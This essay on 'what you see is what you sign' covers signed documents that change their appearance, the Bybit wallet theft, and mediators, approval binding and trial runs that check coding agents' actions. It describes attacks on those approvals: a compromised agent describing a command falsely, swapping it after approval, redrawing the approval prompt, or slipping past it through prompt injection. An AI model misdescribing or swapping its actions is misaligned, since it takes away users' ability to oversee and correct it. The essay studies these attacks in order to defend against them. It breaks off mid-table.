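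The principle "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS, requires the document a signer sees to match the one they sign. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of their possible representations. A valid signature shows that the recipient has the same bits b as the signer, but not that both saw the same representation R(b).

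### Signed documents that change their appearance

Dartmouth College once planned to use digital signatures for homework and expense forms. *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan, 2002) examined whether a signed document would look the same to everyone who opened it. If it didn't, an employee could submit an expense form that showed small amounts to the manager who signed it and large amounts to the person who paid it. A student could hand in a file that loaded its text from a website, receive a timestamp before the deadline, and keep editing the text afterwards.

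These tricks work without breaking the cryptography, because a document's appearance can depend on things outside the file, such as the date, the reader's operating system or the contents of a remote page. In one demonstration, a statement in a Word document read "I did not have" in the first half of the month and "I did have" from the 16th. The file held both versions and a rule for choosing between them, so its bytes never changed and the signature stayed valid.

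The researchers tried their tricks on several commercial products. Signing programs that ignored the type of file accepted all the deceptive Word, Excel and PDF documents. One product built into Microsoft Office did no better, even when a trick altered the open document, because the product checked the signature before the alteration happened. Another blocked most of the attempts but still allowed macros, which are small programs inside documents. Adobe Acrobat resisted the tricks well with one of its two kinds of signature. The date trick worked on the other kind, which displays a mark on the page, and the researchers noted that a document could also include a picture of a valid mark.

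A format whose appearance cannot change would solve the problem, and Austrian law already required one for electronic signatures. Kain and colleagues hesitated to certify any popular format as safe, and doubted that office workers would accept documents plain enough to be safe. A German product seemed to sign an image of each page instead. They expected this to defeat their tricks but couldn't obtain the product for testing. Everyone sees the same thing in an image, but a spreadsheet saved as one can no longer calculate. They also suggested signing the outside values along with the document, which may not be feasible, or checking documents on a computer isolated from outside influences. Their findings stopped Dartmouth from introducing the flawed system.

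### Signed PDFs that change after signing

By 2021, PDF viewers warned users about scripts and outside content that could change a signed page. In *Shadow Attacks*, Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021) found a way to change the page without using either.

The PDF format lets people add material to the end of a signed file, so that several parties can sign the same contract in turn. An addition doesn't change the bytes the first signature covers, so that signature remains valid, and the PDF viewer has to check whether the addition is harmless. In a shadow attack, the attacker hides a second version of the content in the document before anyone signs it. After the signing, the attacker makes a small addition that switches the display to the hidden version. In one example, the signer saw an invitation to sign and receive a reward, while the later reader saw a notice of dismissal under the same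 valid signature.

Of 29 viewers, 16 were vulnerable, including Adobe's and Foxit's. Another ten showed the same warning for this attack as for a legitimate second signature, so a reader could not tell them apart. By December 2020 the researchers had confirmed repairs in 15 viewers, and 11 were still unrepaired. The three viewers that resisted the attack, all on macOS, declared a signature invalid after any addition, which is safe but also rejects the second signature on a legitimate contract.

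*Breaking the Specification* (2021) examined certified PDFs, which are signed documents that allow certain later changes. According to Malwarebytes' *Falsifying and weaponizing certified PDFs* (2021), 15 of the 26 viewers tested were vulnerable to one attack and eight to another. Both attacks placed unauthorised content over the certified page without a warning. In both studies, the attackers used features that make signed documents convenient for groups, so the attacks are hard to prevent without losing that convenience.

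### Checking one screen against another

All of these attacks work on an uninfected computer. Malicious software can go further by displaying one payment and sending another. *Robust WYSIWYS* (Jøsang and AlFayyadh, 2008) proposed a method for making sure that people sign what they see, and *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) presented a remedy for online banking.

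Many banks at the time sent a text message with the payment details and a confirmation code. Customers were supposed to compare the account number in the message with the intended one before typing the code. In an earlier experiment by the group, 21% of users failed to notice that half the digits had changed. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the altered payments went through. The message contained the information customers needed, but checking long numbers is tedious and people do it badly.

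In the 2010 proposal, the phone photographs the payment on the computer's screen, converts the picture into text and compares this with the bank's message. An attacker would have to control both the computer and the phone to go unnoticed. In a trial with 12 people, the phone converted 49 of 60 photographs correctly, so roughly one in five would have needed another attempt. The method also requires two separate devices, so it doesn't work for someone who does all their banking on a phone.

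### From the trusted path to the hardware wallet

A more direct solution is a trusted path, a channel between the user and the system in which untrusted software can neither change what the user sees nor respond on the user's behalf. The idea comes from multi-user computers, where a program could imitate the login screen and collect passwords. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers required a trusted path for login at the higher security levels. Windows NT later had users press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in, because ordinary programs could not intercept that combination.

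A hardware wallet applies the idea to payments. Cryptocurrency has no bank that can cancel a fraudulent transfer, and anyone with the secret key can spend the money. The wallet is a small device that holds the key and has its own screen and buttons. A payment takes five steps:

1. Software on the computer prepares the transaction and sends it to the device.
2. The device reads the transaction and displays it on its own screen.
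3. The owner checks the screen and presses a button on the device.
4. The device signs the transaction with the key, which never leaves it, and returns only the signature.
5. The computer sends the signed transaction to the network, which rejects it if anything has changed since the signing.

The computer can propose a false transaction in the first step, but it cannot control the device's screen or press its button. According to Weng, the transaction details go directly from a secure chip to the screen, bypassing software that an attacker could alter. The fifth step binds the signature to the exact transaction that the device received, so it is not valid for any other. Weng also points out that the owner may not understand the details, even though such a device guarantees that they are shown faithfully.

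### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from the exchange Bybit. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* calls the theft the largest single-day hack up to that time. The FBI attributed it to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet, a store of cryptocurrency whose keys are kept offline. The wallet was a smart contract, a program on the blockchain (the network's shared record of transactions) that released money only when enough people had signed. NCC Group's *In-depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* puts the number at three or more. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe.

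Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last person to sign, described what happened in a livestream about two hours after the theft. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said the team was making a routine transfer to a "warm" wallet, which is used for more frequent payments. He said Safe's page showed the correct address and transaction data, and that the URL was Safe's own.

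The website was genuine, but the attackers had changed its code. Safe reported on 26 February that the attackers had used a developer's compromised machine, and Bybit's investigators reached the same conclusion, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*. The security company Hacken dates the change to two days before the theft and says the added code altered the transaction during signing and falsified what the page displayed.

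The signers actually approved a "delegatecall", an instruction for the wallet to run another contract's code as though it were its own. That code belonged to the attackers and gave them control of the wallet, which they then emptied. In the earlier notation, the page displayed a picture of b′, the routine transfer, while the devices received and signed b.

The signers used Ledger hardware wallets, which gave them a second screen that the altered website could not tamper with. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they signed blindly, without verifying the full details on the device. Cyfrin, a company that checks smart contracts for flaws, puts more of the blame on the display. It describes a series of thefts in which people authorised transactions they couldn't read. If a hardware wallet has no description of the contract, it shows the transaction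 data in hexadecimal (bytes written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), so the problem persists, in Cyfrin's words, "on a more trustworthy screen".

Cyfrin's explanation is more useful for designers. A careful signer can check an unreadable string by computing the expected string on a separate computer and comparing the two. But this is at least as tedious as the comparison that bank customers performed badly, and signers have little reason to attempt it for a routine transfer. Requiring three approvals added little protection because every signer relied on the same falsified page.

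### Turning raw data into readable fields

Clear signing replaces the hexadecimal with a description that a person can read. ERC-7730, a proposed standard for the Ethereum network, defines a format for the files used to produce these descriptions. Each file identifies a contract, lists the contract's actions, and specifies how the device should label and format each value.

Suppose someone sends 25 USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. The instruction to the token's contract is 68 bytes long, or 136 hexadecimal digits. The amount appears in it as 17d7840, the hexadecimal form of 25,000,000, because the contract counts in millionths of a token. With the right labels and number of decimal places, the device can show "Send 25 USDC" and the recipient's address. Many wallets recognise a transfer this simple without a description of the contract, but they need one for less common contracts.

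If the device used eight decimal places instead of six, it would display the same payment as 0.25 USDC, but the signature would still cover 17d7840. The budget spreadsheet described earlier misled people in much the same way. Someone who can't read the raw data can't check the description of it either, so they have to trust whoever wrote it. A developer who reads a coding agent's summary of its own command is in the same position.

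Ledger proposed the format in 2024. The developers of an application usually write the file for their own contracts and submit it to a public registry on GitHub as a pull request. To check the file properly, a reviewer must compare it with the contract's code. The reviewer does this in a diff, so the check has all the weaknesses of a diff view. The device must also confirm that it has received the reviewed file, because a compromised computer could otherwise supply a false one.

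Even so, a public file is more trustworthy than Safe's web page was. The script on that page targeted Bybit and was there for two days, so other users had little chance of noticing it. Anyone can inspect a public file before relying on it, and an attacker can't easily falsify it for a single victim. But a mistake in the file misleads everyone who uses that contract.

Clear signing is not yet the usual practice. Its working group's slogan is "What You See Is What You Sign", but Cyfrin still describes blind signing as the norm and readable transactions as the goal. A contract without a description file is still as unreadable as before.

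A description also can't explain everything a transaction will do. A file for Bybit's wallet contract could have labelled the request as an instruction to run outside code, so the signers would have known it was no ordinary transfer, but not what the code at the attackers' address did. The same limit applies to `npm test`. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin, 2026) treats wallet signing as a problem of interpretability. This sets a higher standard than accurate labels, because it requires that the signer be able to understand what the signature will bring about.

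An exchange can protect itself further by refusing to sign any transaction that its devices can't describe. Bybit could follow this rule easily, since moving money between its own wallets is predictable and needs only a few kinds of transaction. The rule would be much harder for someone who uses new applications every week, because new contracts are the least likely to have a description that anyone has checked.

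## Describing an action from outside the agent

Coding agents usually have no separate screen like a hardware wallet's, and the agent that proposes a command often also writes the description of it. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng instead uses a mediator, a program outside the agent that intercepts each action, describes it to the person and enforces their answer. Weng calls the goal consent integrity.

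### Four conditions for an honest approval

A system has consent integrity if it meets four conditions for every action that has consequences:

1. The mediator computes the description from the action itself, not from anything the agent says about it.
2. The description includes all the facts about the action that matter for security, even if the command disguises them.
3. The description and the answer travel over a trusted path, so the agent cannot draw on the display, cover it or answer for the person.
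4. The approval is bound to the action described, so no other action can run under it.

The facts that matter for the second condition are whether the action sends data over the network (and where), runs downloaded code, reads passwords or keys, permanently destroys data, gains extra privileges, or writes outside the project.

Each failure described earlier breaks a different condition. A dialog that shows "Run the test suite" above a command that does something else breaks the first. The GhostApproval dialog broke the second by not showing that the real file was outside the project. OpenClaw's tool titles broke the third because they could redraw the terminal around the approval question. An agent that swaps the command after the person has answered breaks the fourth.

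### Why an agent is harder to describe than a payment

A wallet uses a separate device to describe the payment because the computer may be compromised, whereas an agent that may be compromised also describes its own actions. Weng assumes the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the agent does and writes, and also knows how the mediator works. The mediator may show the agent's explanation only if it is labeled as untrusted.

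The other difference is that an agent's action needs much more interpretation. A simple payment is mainly a recipient and an amount, which a device can display almost unchanged. An agent's action reaches the operating system as a request to start a program, write a file or open a connection. The important part of the action may be encoded, or it may be inside a script that the command only names. In Weng's example, the agent describes a command as "Apply the recommended editor settings". The mediator decodes the command and reports that it runs code from the network, including the address.

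No analyser can do this for every action. A compiled program, for example, may show very little of what it will do. Weng therefore defines a weaker, achievable version of the second condition. The mediator must report every relevant fact that its analyser can reliably extract, and must label anything the analyser cannot classify as uninspectable or high-risk. It must never present a dangerous action as safe, a failure Weng calls a silent approval bypass.

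### From interception to execution

The mediator handles an action in six steps:

1. It intercepts the action before it takes effect.
2. It analyses the action, removing padding, decoding hidden parts and looking for the facts listed above.
3. It renders a description from those facts.
4. It asks the person over the trusted path, but only if it has found a danger or could not inspect the action.
5. It compares the hash of the action about to run with the hash of the approved one. A hash is a short number computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different number.
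6. It executes the action if the hashes match, and otherwise refuses.

If a command runs a script, the analyser also reads the script, because a command such as `npm test` reveals little about what it will do. The analyser also tracks where files came from. If the agent writes a harmless script and then runs it, the mediator can reuse its earlier verdict. If the script came from the network, running it counts as running downloaded code. This tracking is only approximate, because the analyser treats a program the agent built locally as trusted, even though the build may have included outside packages.

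Weng built the analysis, the rendering and the hash comparison in about 500 lines of Python. The prototype assumes the other two parts, complete interception and the trusted path. Complete interception would require a sandbox that sends every command, file write, network connection and tool call through the mediator. If the agent had any other route to the disk, it could avoid the remaining five steps.

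### Binding an approval to one file edit

Suppose Ana's agent asks to change the first line of `welcome.txt` in her shop project from "Hello" to "Good morning". The mediator records the operation, the file's canonical path, the old text and the new text in a fixed format, then hashes the record. Ana reads the description and approves. If the agent then submits the same edit with "Good evening", the hash is different and the mediator blocks it.

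The format is fixed so that two ways of writing the same edit give the same hash. Otherwise, the mediator would refuse harmless requests. Two different edits must never produce the same record. The canonical path prevents the substitution in GhostApproval, as long as the mediator checks the path again when writing.

A matching hash does not stop the agent from repeating an action. If Ana approves adding the line "Closed on Monday", the agent could submit the same edit again and add the line twice. Each approval must therefore expire after one use. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies this rule in its mediator for customer-service agents and requires a new confirmation if the action or its consequences change. It also separates information from permission, so a customer who explains why they might cancel an order has not yet agreed to cancel it.

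The file itself may also change while Ana is reading. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the current state of whatever the action will affect, and cancels the approval if that state changes. In Ana's case, the mediator could include a hash of the whole file in its record. It would then reject the edit if a colleague had changed the file, even if the first line was still "Hello".

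### What the prototype flagged and what it missed

Weng tested the analyser on 1,330 commands involving 478 programs from an outside source, GTFOBins, a community catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of the commands and let the rest pass silently. To represent normal use, Weng took 28,798 example commands for 6,503 tools from tldr-pages, a collection of short guides. The prototype prompted for 95.9% of these and marked 87.0% as uninspectable.

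| Analyser's response | Catalogued misuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype marked normal commands as uninspectable more often than it did misuses, so the label gives a reader no reason to suspect an attack. A prompt that names a danger is more informative, but the analyser produced one for fewer than a third of the misuses. Some normal commands also warrant such a prompt, because they delete files or use administrator privileges.

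Normal commands were even less likely than misuses to pass without a prompt, probably because the two collections cover different programs. The tldr guides include thousands of obscure tools that the analyser doesn't recognise, and 83.4% of the normal commands were uninspectable for that reason alone. Developers mostly use a few familiar tools, so they would probably see fewer prompts than in the benchmark. But at the benchmark's rate, a developer would reach 50 prompts after about 52 commands, and after 50 prompts the testers in Anthropic's study refused very few dangerous commands.

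The prototype did much better on a small set of cases that Weng wrote. It explained 17 of 22 hostile actions and marked the other five as uninspectable, with no false alarms on ten harmless tasks. It also refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval. Weng warns against relying on these results because the same person wrote the analyser and the cases. An earlier version had also let nothing through on Weng's cases but missed common misuses of trusted tools. Weng treats the swap attempts as a demonstration that the comparison works, not as a measurement.

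The GTFOBins result is more independent, though not completely. Silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0% after Weng widened the range of dangers the analyser recognises. Weng measured this improvement on the same catalogue, so the prototype might do worse on misuses outside it.

### Why the trust list causes both errors

The analyser has a list of trusted tools that can run without a prompt unless it finds a danger. Every misuse that passed silently used a tool on this list, while most of the needless prompts came from tools not on it. Shortening the list would reduce the silent passes but increase the prompts, and lengthening it would do the opposite. With an empty list, the mediator would prompt for nearly everything.

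The underlying problem is that the list classifies a tool by its name, but the harm depends on how someone uses it. Better analysis of each command can reduce both errors somewhat, as the fall from 15.0% to 10.0% suggests. But Weng argues that a mediator that only examines actions before they run cannot avoid the trade-off. To avoid it, a mediator would probably have to observe what programs do as they run, or limit what each one can do.

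In practice, users make their own trust lists. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off approval prompts for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks. In automatic mode, the program ignores any user-made rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so commands covered by such a rule still go to the classifier. The classifier interrupts people far less than Weng's analyser does, but it does not give them an independent description to check.

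### What remains untested

Weng, the paper's only author, presents it as a first formulation of the idea with a proof of concept. The prototype never ran with a commercial agent. The tests used a simple program that gave a harmless description while attempting something else. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether a developer would understand an accurate warning or act on it.

The lack of a trusted path matters most, because without one a compromised agent could overwrite even a perfect description or answer the approval question itself. Weng notes that the trusted path is weakest in an ordinary terminal on a shared machine, where many coding agents run, and strongest on a separate device.

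These gaps don't weaken the four conditions, which are useful for judging any approval system. But the percentages describe one analyser with one trust list, and don't show how well a complete mediator would protect anyone.

### A working version in a browser

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that use web pages, and describes software that includes two of the parts that Weng left out. The software displays the approval in the browser's own interface, where a web page cannot draw, and runs with live models. It reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the agent is about to submit, and ignores the label on the button. When the form is sent, it checks the recipient and amount again and stops if either has changed.

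The test covered 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Without any approval step, 78% of attack attempts succeeded. A dialog based on the button's label reduced this only to 72%, while the new display reduced it to zero. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the display and 80% without it.

The approvers were simulated, and the one using the new display refused every action the display marked as high-risk. The experiment therefore shows that the display marked the right actions, but not that people would pay attention to it. Weng's interpretation problem is also much smaller for web forms, which usually have separate fields for the recipient and the amount, whereas a shell command can do almost anything.

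### A gateway that measures each safeguard separately

*Approve What, Exactly?* implements a gateway on a separate computer that meets most of Weng's conditions. Each tool has to declare in advance what kinds of values it accepts, which makes its actions easier to describe. The gateway writes the description, the user's phone signs a hash of the action, and the gateway runs its own stored copy instead of whatever the agent submits later. The paper also gives a software-checked proof, based on a mathematical model of the design, that an approval works only for the approved action and only once. The proof assumes that the approval page works as designed and that the person decides from the gateway's description.

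In a comparison of gateway versions, swapping or repeating an action after approval succeeded every time when approvals were not bound to an action, and never when they were.

The independent description mattered when the agent lied. When the agent wrote a false description, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against simulated approvers who compared the description with the task. When the gateway wrote the description, the success rate fell to 3%. But it stayed at 54% if the approver believed the agent's explanation, which the gateway still displayed in a box marked untrusted. Removing the box reduced the rate to 5%. Weng's rule of labelling the agent's text may therefore be too lenient for people who read the explanation first.

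The researchers also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because placeholder text in the test messages looked suspicious. Without those cases, the figure would have been about 2%. In one example, the agent truthfully said it was sending a report to the user's boss but did not mention a hidden second recipient. All 15 models approved the agent's version and refused the gateway's.

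The separate phone made no measurable difference compared with an accurate display on the agent's own computer. None of the experiments included an attack on the computer's display, so this result doesn't show that a trusted path is unnecessary. The phone is useful if the computer may be compromised, or if someone later needs proof of what the user approved.

### Binding in released products

The same researchers tested existing software for building agents and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Four allowed the action to be changed after approval, three prevented this, and one prevented it only partly. The best outside design they tested was Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which added a binding rule in June 2026. The rule ties each approval to a hash of the whole action, allows it to be used only once, and does not accept a language model's answer as a person's approval.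 The toolkit leaves the display to the developer.

OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* describes binding for commands that run on a connected computer. OpenClaw stores the exact command, the working folder and, where possible, the program's location. If the agent changes the command after requesting approval, OpenClaw refuses to run it. When a command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to bind the script file, and refuses to run the command if the file changes before execution. If it can't identify exactly one file to bind, it does not allow approval. This is stricter than Weng's mediator, which would mark such a command as uninspectable and let the person decide.

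According to OpenClaw's documentation, this method does not cover every way a program can load code. Binding also did not help when OpenClaw's dialog cut off long commands, because the program ran exactly the command it had stored.

Other proposals would turn a person's approval into a record that outsiders can check. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the person uses a passkey, a login key stored on their own device, to sign a hash of the specific action. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted for discussion as an internet standard, proposes a signed receipt that remains valid outside the system that ran the agent. As with signed documents, neither record would prove what the person saw.

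### When the exact command does more than expected

A command can have effects that the approval did not mention, even when it runs exactly as approved. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a developer who lets Claude Code run one exact Git command to save a set of changes. The project contains a hook, a small script that Git runs automatically, which adds every changed file to the set. The agent runs the approved command unchanged, but the saved changes also include a file of rough notes that the developer meant to leave out. This happened in 9 of 20 test runs, although no attacker was involved and the agent was doing ordinary work.

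Wang built a stronger form of binding that also ties an approval to a particular agent and session. This binding stopped another agent or a later session from reusing an approval, but made no significant difference to the Git problem, because the command still matched. In the earlier notation, b had not changed, but E(b) also depended on the hook.

Weng's second condition doesn't clearly cover this case either. The hook sends nothing over the network and writes nothing outside the project, so it involves none of the listed dangers. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) recommends including such effects in the approval before the person decides. For the Git command, the mediator would have to find and interpret the hook, or run the command in isolation first and see which files it saved.

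## Running an action in isolation and showing its effects

The mediator could run the Git command in isolation, where changes are easy to discard, then compare the files before and after and show the developer that the saved changes include the rough notes. In the earlier notation, the developer would then see a picture of E(b), what the command did, instead of a picture of b.

The idea is older than coding agents. *One Way Isolation* (Sun, 2005) proposed an environment where administrators could try a new configuration before applying it to a working system. MIT CSAIL's *Mbox* describes a tool that runs a program on a layered copy of the file system, lists the network activity and changed files, and lets the user keep or ignore the changes.

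### From snapshot to decision

A trial run has five steps:

1. The system takes a snapshot of the files, or places an empty layer over them to hold any changes.
2. It runs the command in isolation. The command can read the existing files, but its changes go into the layer.
3. It records which files the command changes, which programs it starts and which network connections it attempts.
4. It turns the record into a report.
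5. It keeps or discards the changes, depending on the answer.

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues) presents a Linux tool that runs a command in isolation and shows its effects when the user types `try` before it. In one example, a language model has written a script to clean up its own folder. If the user runs the script from the wrong directory, it deletes every file the user is allowed to delete. With `try`, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` listed as deleted and can reject the changes before losing anything.

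Some commands have a "dry run" option, which predicts their effects without carrying them out. But the prediction comes from separate code that can be wrong. The dry run of `rsync`, a file-copying program, left some effects out of its log, whereas `try` reported all of them. Running commands with `try` was slower, averaging 0.26 seconds against 0.03 for the dry runs tested.

People who used `try` often discarded changes when a command had written outside the expected folder or changed more files than expected. Both problems are easy to see in a list of effects but hard to predict from the command itself.

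Keeping the files from the trial is safer than running the command again after approval, because the second run might do something different.

### The "Shall We Approve?" study

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that uses trial runs to approve a coding agent's shell commands. The approver is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and no people took part in the tests.

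Caper runs each command in a container without network access and holds back the output until the approver decides. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the resulting files and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer.

The raw record of a command had a median size of 62.5 kilobytes, most of it routine, while Caper's report had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes. The report keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts, output and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. Next to each output or connection, it lists the files that the same process had read earlier, because the process may be sending their contents. It also gives the number of events it leaves out. The approver receives this report together with the user's task, the conversation and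 the command.

In one case, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The command contained only the script's name, but the report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to reach three outside addresses, and the approver blocked it.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development tasks that can easily lead to harm, such as a leaked key or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always a mistake. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and each system attempted each task once.

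| System | Harm in SABER | Harm from hidden tools | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper caused the least harm of the seven approval systems tested, but the comparison was not entirely even. The researchers replaced the model in Claude Code's classifier with GPT-5.6 Luna, so Anthropic's own version might score differently. YoloFS, from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, holds an agent's file changes for a person to review at the end. The test counted harm from changes still awaiting that review, though a person might have rejected some of them.

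A comparison using the same approver throughout gives better evidence for trial runs:

| What the approver received | Harm from hidden tools | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver predicted effects prevented at least as much harm as showing it observed ones, but left it so unsure that it still blocked most of the safe twins. Observed effects mainly helped the approver let harmless commands through. When the researchers used a weaker model as the approver, observed effects again reduced mistaken blocks, from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so a good report did not make up for the model's poor judgement.

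The trial run added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and the total cost per SABER task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. The agent safely completed fewer SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without any approval (57.4%). Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks, but SABER doesn't pair its tasks with safe versions, so it is unclear how many of those blocks were necessary.

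### What follows for human reviewers

People who see only a command have the same problem as a model that sees only a command, so they should benefit from the same evidence, but whether they do is unknown. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) describe another system that observes commands as they run, *FLOWSH*, and write that nobody has verified whether its information improves users' decisions. The earlier experiment with 80 volunteers gives some reason for hope, because people who saw more facts about an action approved fewer harmful requests.

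The amount of reading is a problem, however. A 0.9-kilobyte report fills about half of a traditional terminal window, but a report at Caper's eight-kilobyte maximum fills more than four windows. Caper's approver made about ten decisions per SABER task, and few developers would read that many reports for every task they gave an agent.

One way to reduce the reading is to review all the changes once, at the end. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested this with 11 tasks that caused hidden damage. YoloFS showed the agent the effects of each command, and the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal. In one of these, it saw that a script had deleted the source folder but assumed this was part of deploying the project. The project's owner would probably have recognized the deletion as a mistake, and could still have rejected it.

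Another way is to ask for approval only when a command breaks a rule. FLOWSH tracks whether a command has read confidential or untrusted data, and requests approval if the command then tries to do something unsafe with it, such as sending it to an outsider. In 39 of 45 simulated attacks, the first request concerned the attack itself, so a person would seldom have had to approve harmless actions first.

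### A build with 293 changes

Suppose Ana's agent wants to rebuild her shop's website by running `npm run build`. In a trial run, the build creates 240 web pages and pictures in the `public` folder, deletes 12 old pages there, and creates 40 temporary files in `.cache`. It also rounds one price in `products.csv`, the product list Ana maintains by hand. The script is harmless, but Ana would want to know that it changed her data.

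A list with one change per row would fill more than 12 terminal windows. If the program sorted it alphabetically and showed only the first 24 rows, Ana would see nothing but temporary files. A better report groups the generated files and puts the exception first:

| Entry | Changes |
|---|---|
| `products.csv`: one price changed from 4.995 to 5.00 | 1 |
| `public`: 240 files created, 12 deleted | 252 |
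| `.cache`: 40 files created | 40 |
| Outside the project: nothing changed, no connections attempted | 0 |

The counts add up to 293, so the report accounts for every change, and Ana can expand a group to see the names. The program should group only files that the build can recreate. It should separately list changes to files a person wrote, anything outside the project, any reading of keys, and files that could cause commands to run later. Before the run, Ana or the program has to choose which folders to group. If that choice came from the project's own files, an attacker could use it to hide a change, as with GitHub's setting for generated files.

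The entry for `products.csv` also has to show the price, or Ana would learn only that the file had become one byte shorter. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from Caper's reports, the number of harmful overwrites rose from three to ten, while deletions hardly changed. *ShellVis* (2026) also shows what each command inside a script did, so Ana could find the step that rounded the price.

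Ana might want to keep the new pages but not the new price. `try` allows this, but the website would then show 5.00 while her product list had 4.995. FLOWSH avoids such mismatches by making the user accept or reject all of a command's file changes together.

An attacker can choose some of the file names in a report. In the Inspektor Gadget case, one such name erased the line above it. The report therefore needs to be displayed with the same precautions as any other outside text.

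### What a trial run cannot undo or predict

Discarding the layer undoes only the changes made inside it. As *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) points out, a file snapshot cannot "un-send" a web request. If an agent has rented a cloud server, undoing that takes another request to shut it down. Caper avoids the problem by switching off the network, but many commands need to download something. FLOWSH instead holds back any request that breaks its rules, and the agent can ask for permission to try again. It checks even requests to read a page, because the address can carry data out.

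Reading a secret can't be undone either, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a protected file.

*DeltaBox* (2026) explains that restoring files without restoring the programs that were using them leaves the two inconsistent. For example, a server that has already loaded new settings will keep using them after the old settings file is restored. *NaSh* (2025) notes that programs outside the layer can't see the changes inside it. If Ana's browser runs outside the layer, she can't look at the new pages before deciding whether to keep them.

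A trial also shows only one run. A program may behave differently on another date or another computer, and a malicious one may detect the isolation and wait. It could also leave a script that runs the next time the computer starts. The report would list the new file, but the reader would have to work out what the script would do. Wu and colleagues add that an attacker could split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Neither of their test sets included an attacker who adapted to Caper in these ways. Lamprou and colleagues say that `try` is meant for accidents and everyday mistakes, not for programs that try to escape it.

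### A second model as a reader

A language model can read the raw text of a file or report before a person does and point out characters the person can't see, as Claude Code did with the hidden line in jqwik. An ordinary program is better at finding these characters, because it can check every code point and nothing written in the text can make it stop. The model is more useful for judging whether the characters belong there, as they might in Persian text.

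A model that reads hostile text may follow it, so Anthropic divides the work in Claude Code's automatic mode. One program scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent, and adds a warning if something looks like a prompt injection. The classifier that approves actions receives neither that material nor the agent's explanations. When Anthropic included both, the classifier became worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's instructions.

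Caper also found that, on the tasks with hidden tools, harm fell from 7.8% to 1.0% when the approver saw only the command and its effects, without the conversation. But these tasks were unusually easy to judge without knowing the request, because the damaged file was never related to it. Caper tells its approver to treat everything it reads as evidence, not instructions, but the researchers concede that planted text could still mislead the approver.

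*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) replaces the model with fixed rules for this reason. It also runs each command in isolation, then checks the observed effects against the rules. It blocked every attack that it could fully trace, but wrongly stopped 2.3% to 5.0% of harmless runs. It could not follow data through databases or background services, and fixed rules cannot catch a harmful change that breaks none of them.

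A model can help a reviewer most safely if it can add warnings but not remove anything. `try` has an optional module that uses a model to summarise the effects, because long lists overwhelm people. If Ana read only that summary, she would depend on the model to include the price. She also needs the grouped list, produced by a program that doesn't take instructions from the files it describes.

### Limiting what the agent can do

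A sandbox restricts an agent no matter what anyone approves, but Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that it has to limit access to both files and the network. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's login keys. Without file limits, it could change files that help it escape the sandbox and reach the network. The web version of Claude Code also keeps Git passwords outside the sandbox so that the agent can't leak them. A separate program checks a request before adding the password, for example to make sure that the agent is changing only the permitted branch.

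But tighter limits can prevent useful work. Kim and colleagues compared several settings with nobody available to approve anything. They assumed the worst case, that an attacker fully controls the model once it has read a hostile text.

| Limits on the agent | Office tasks completed | Terminal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
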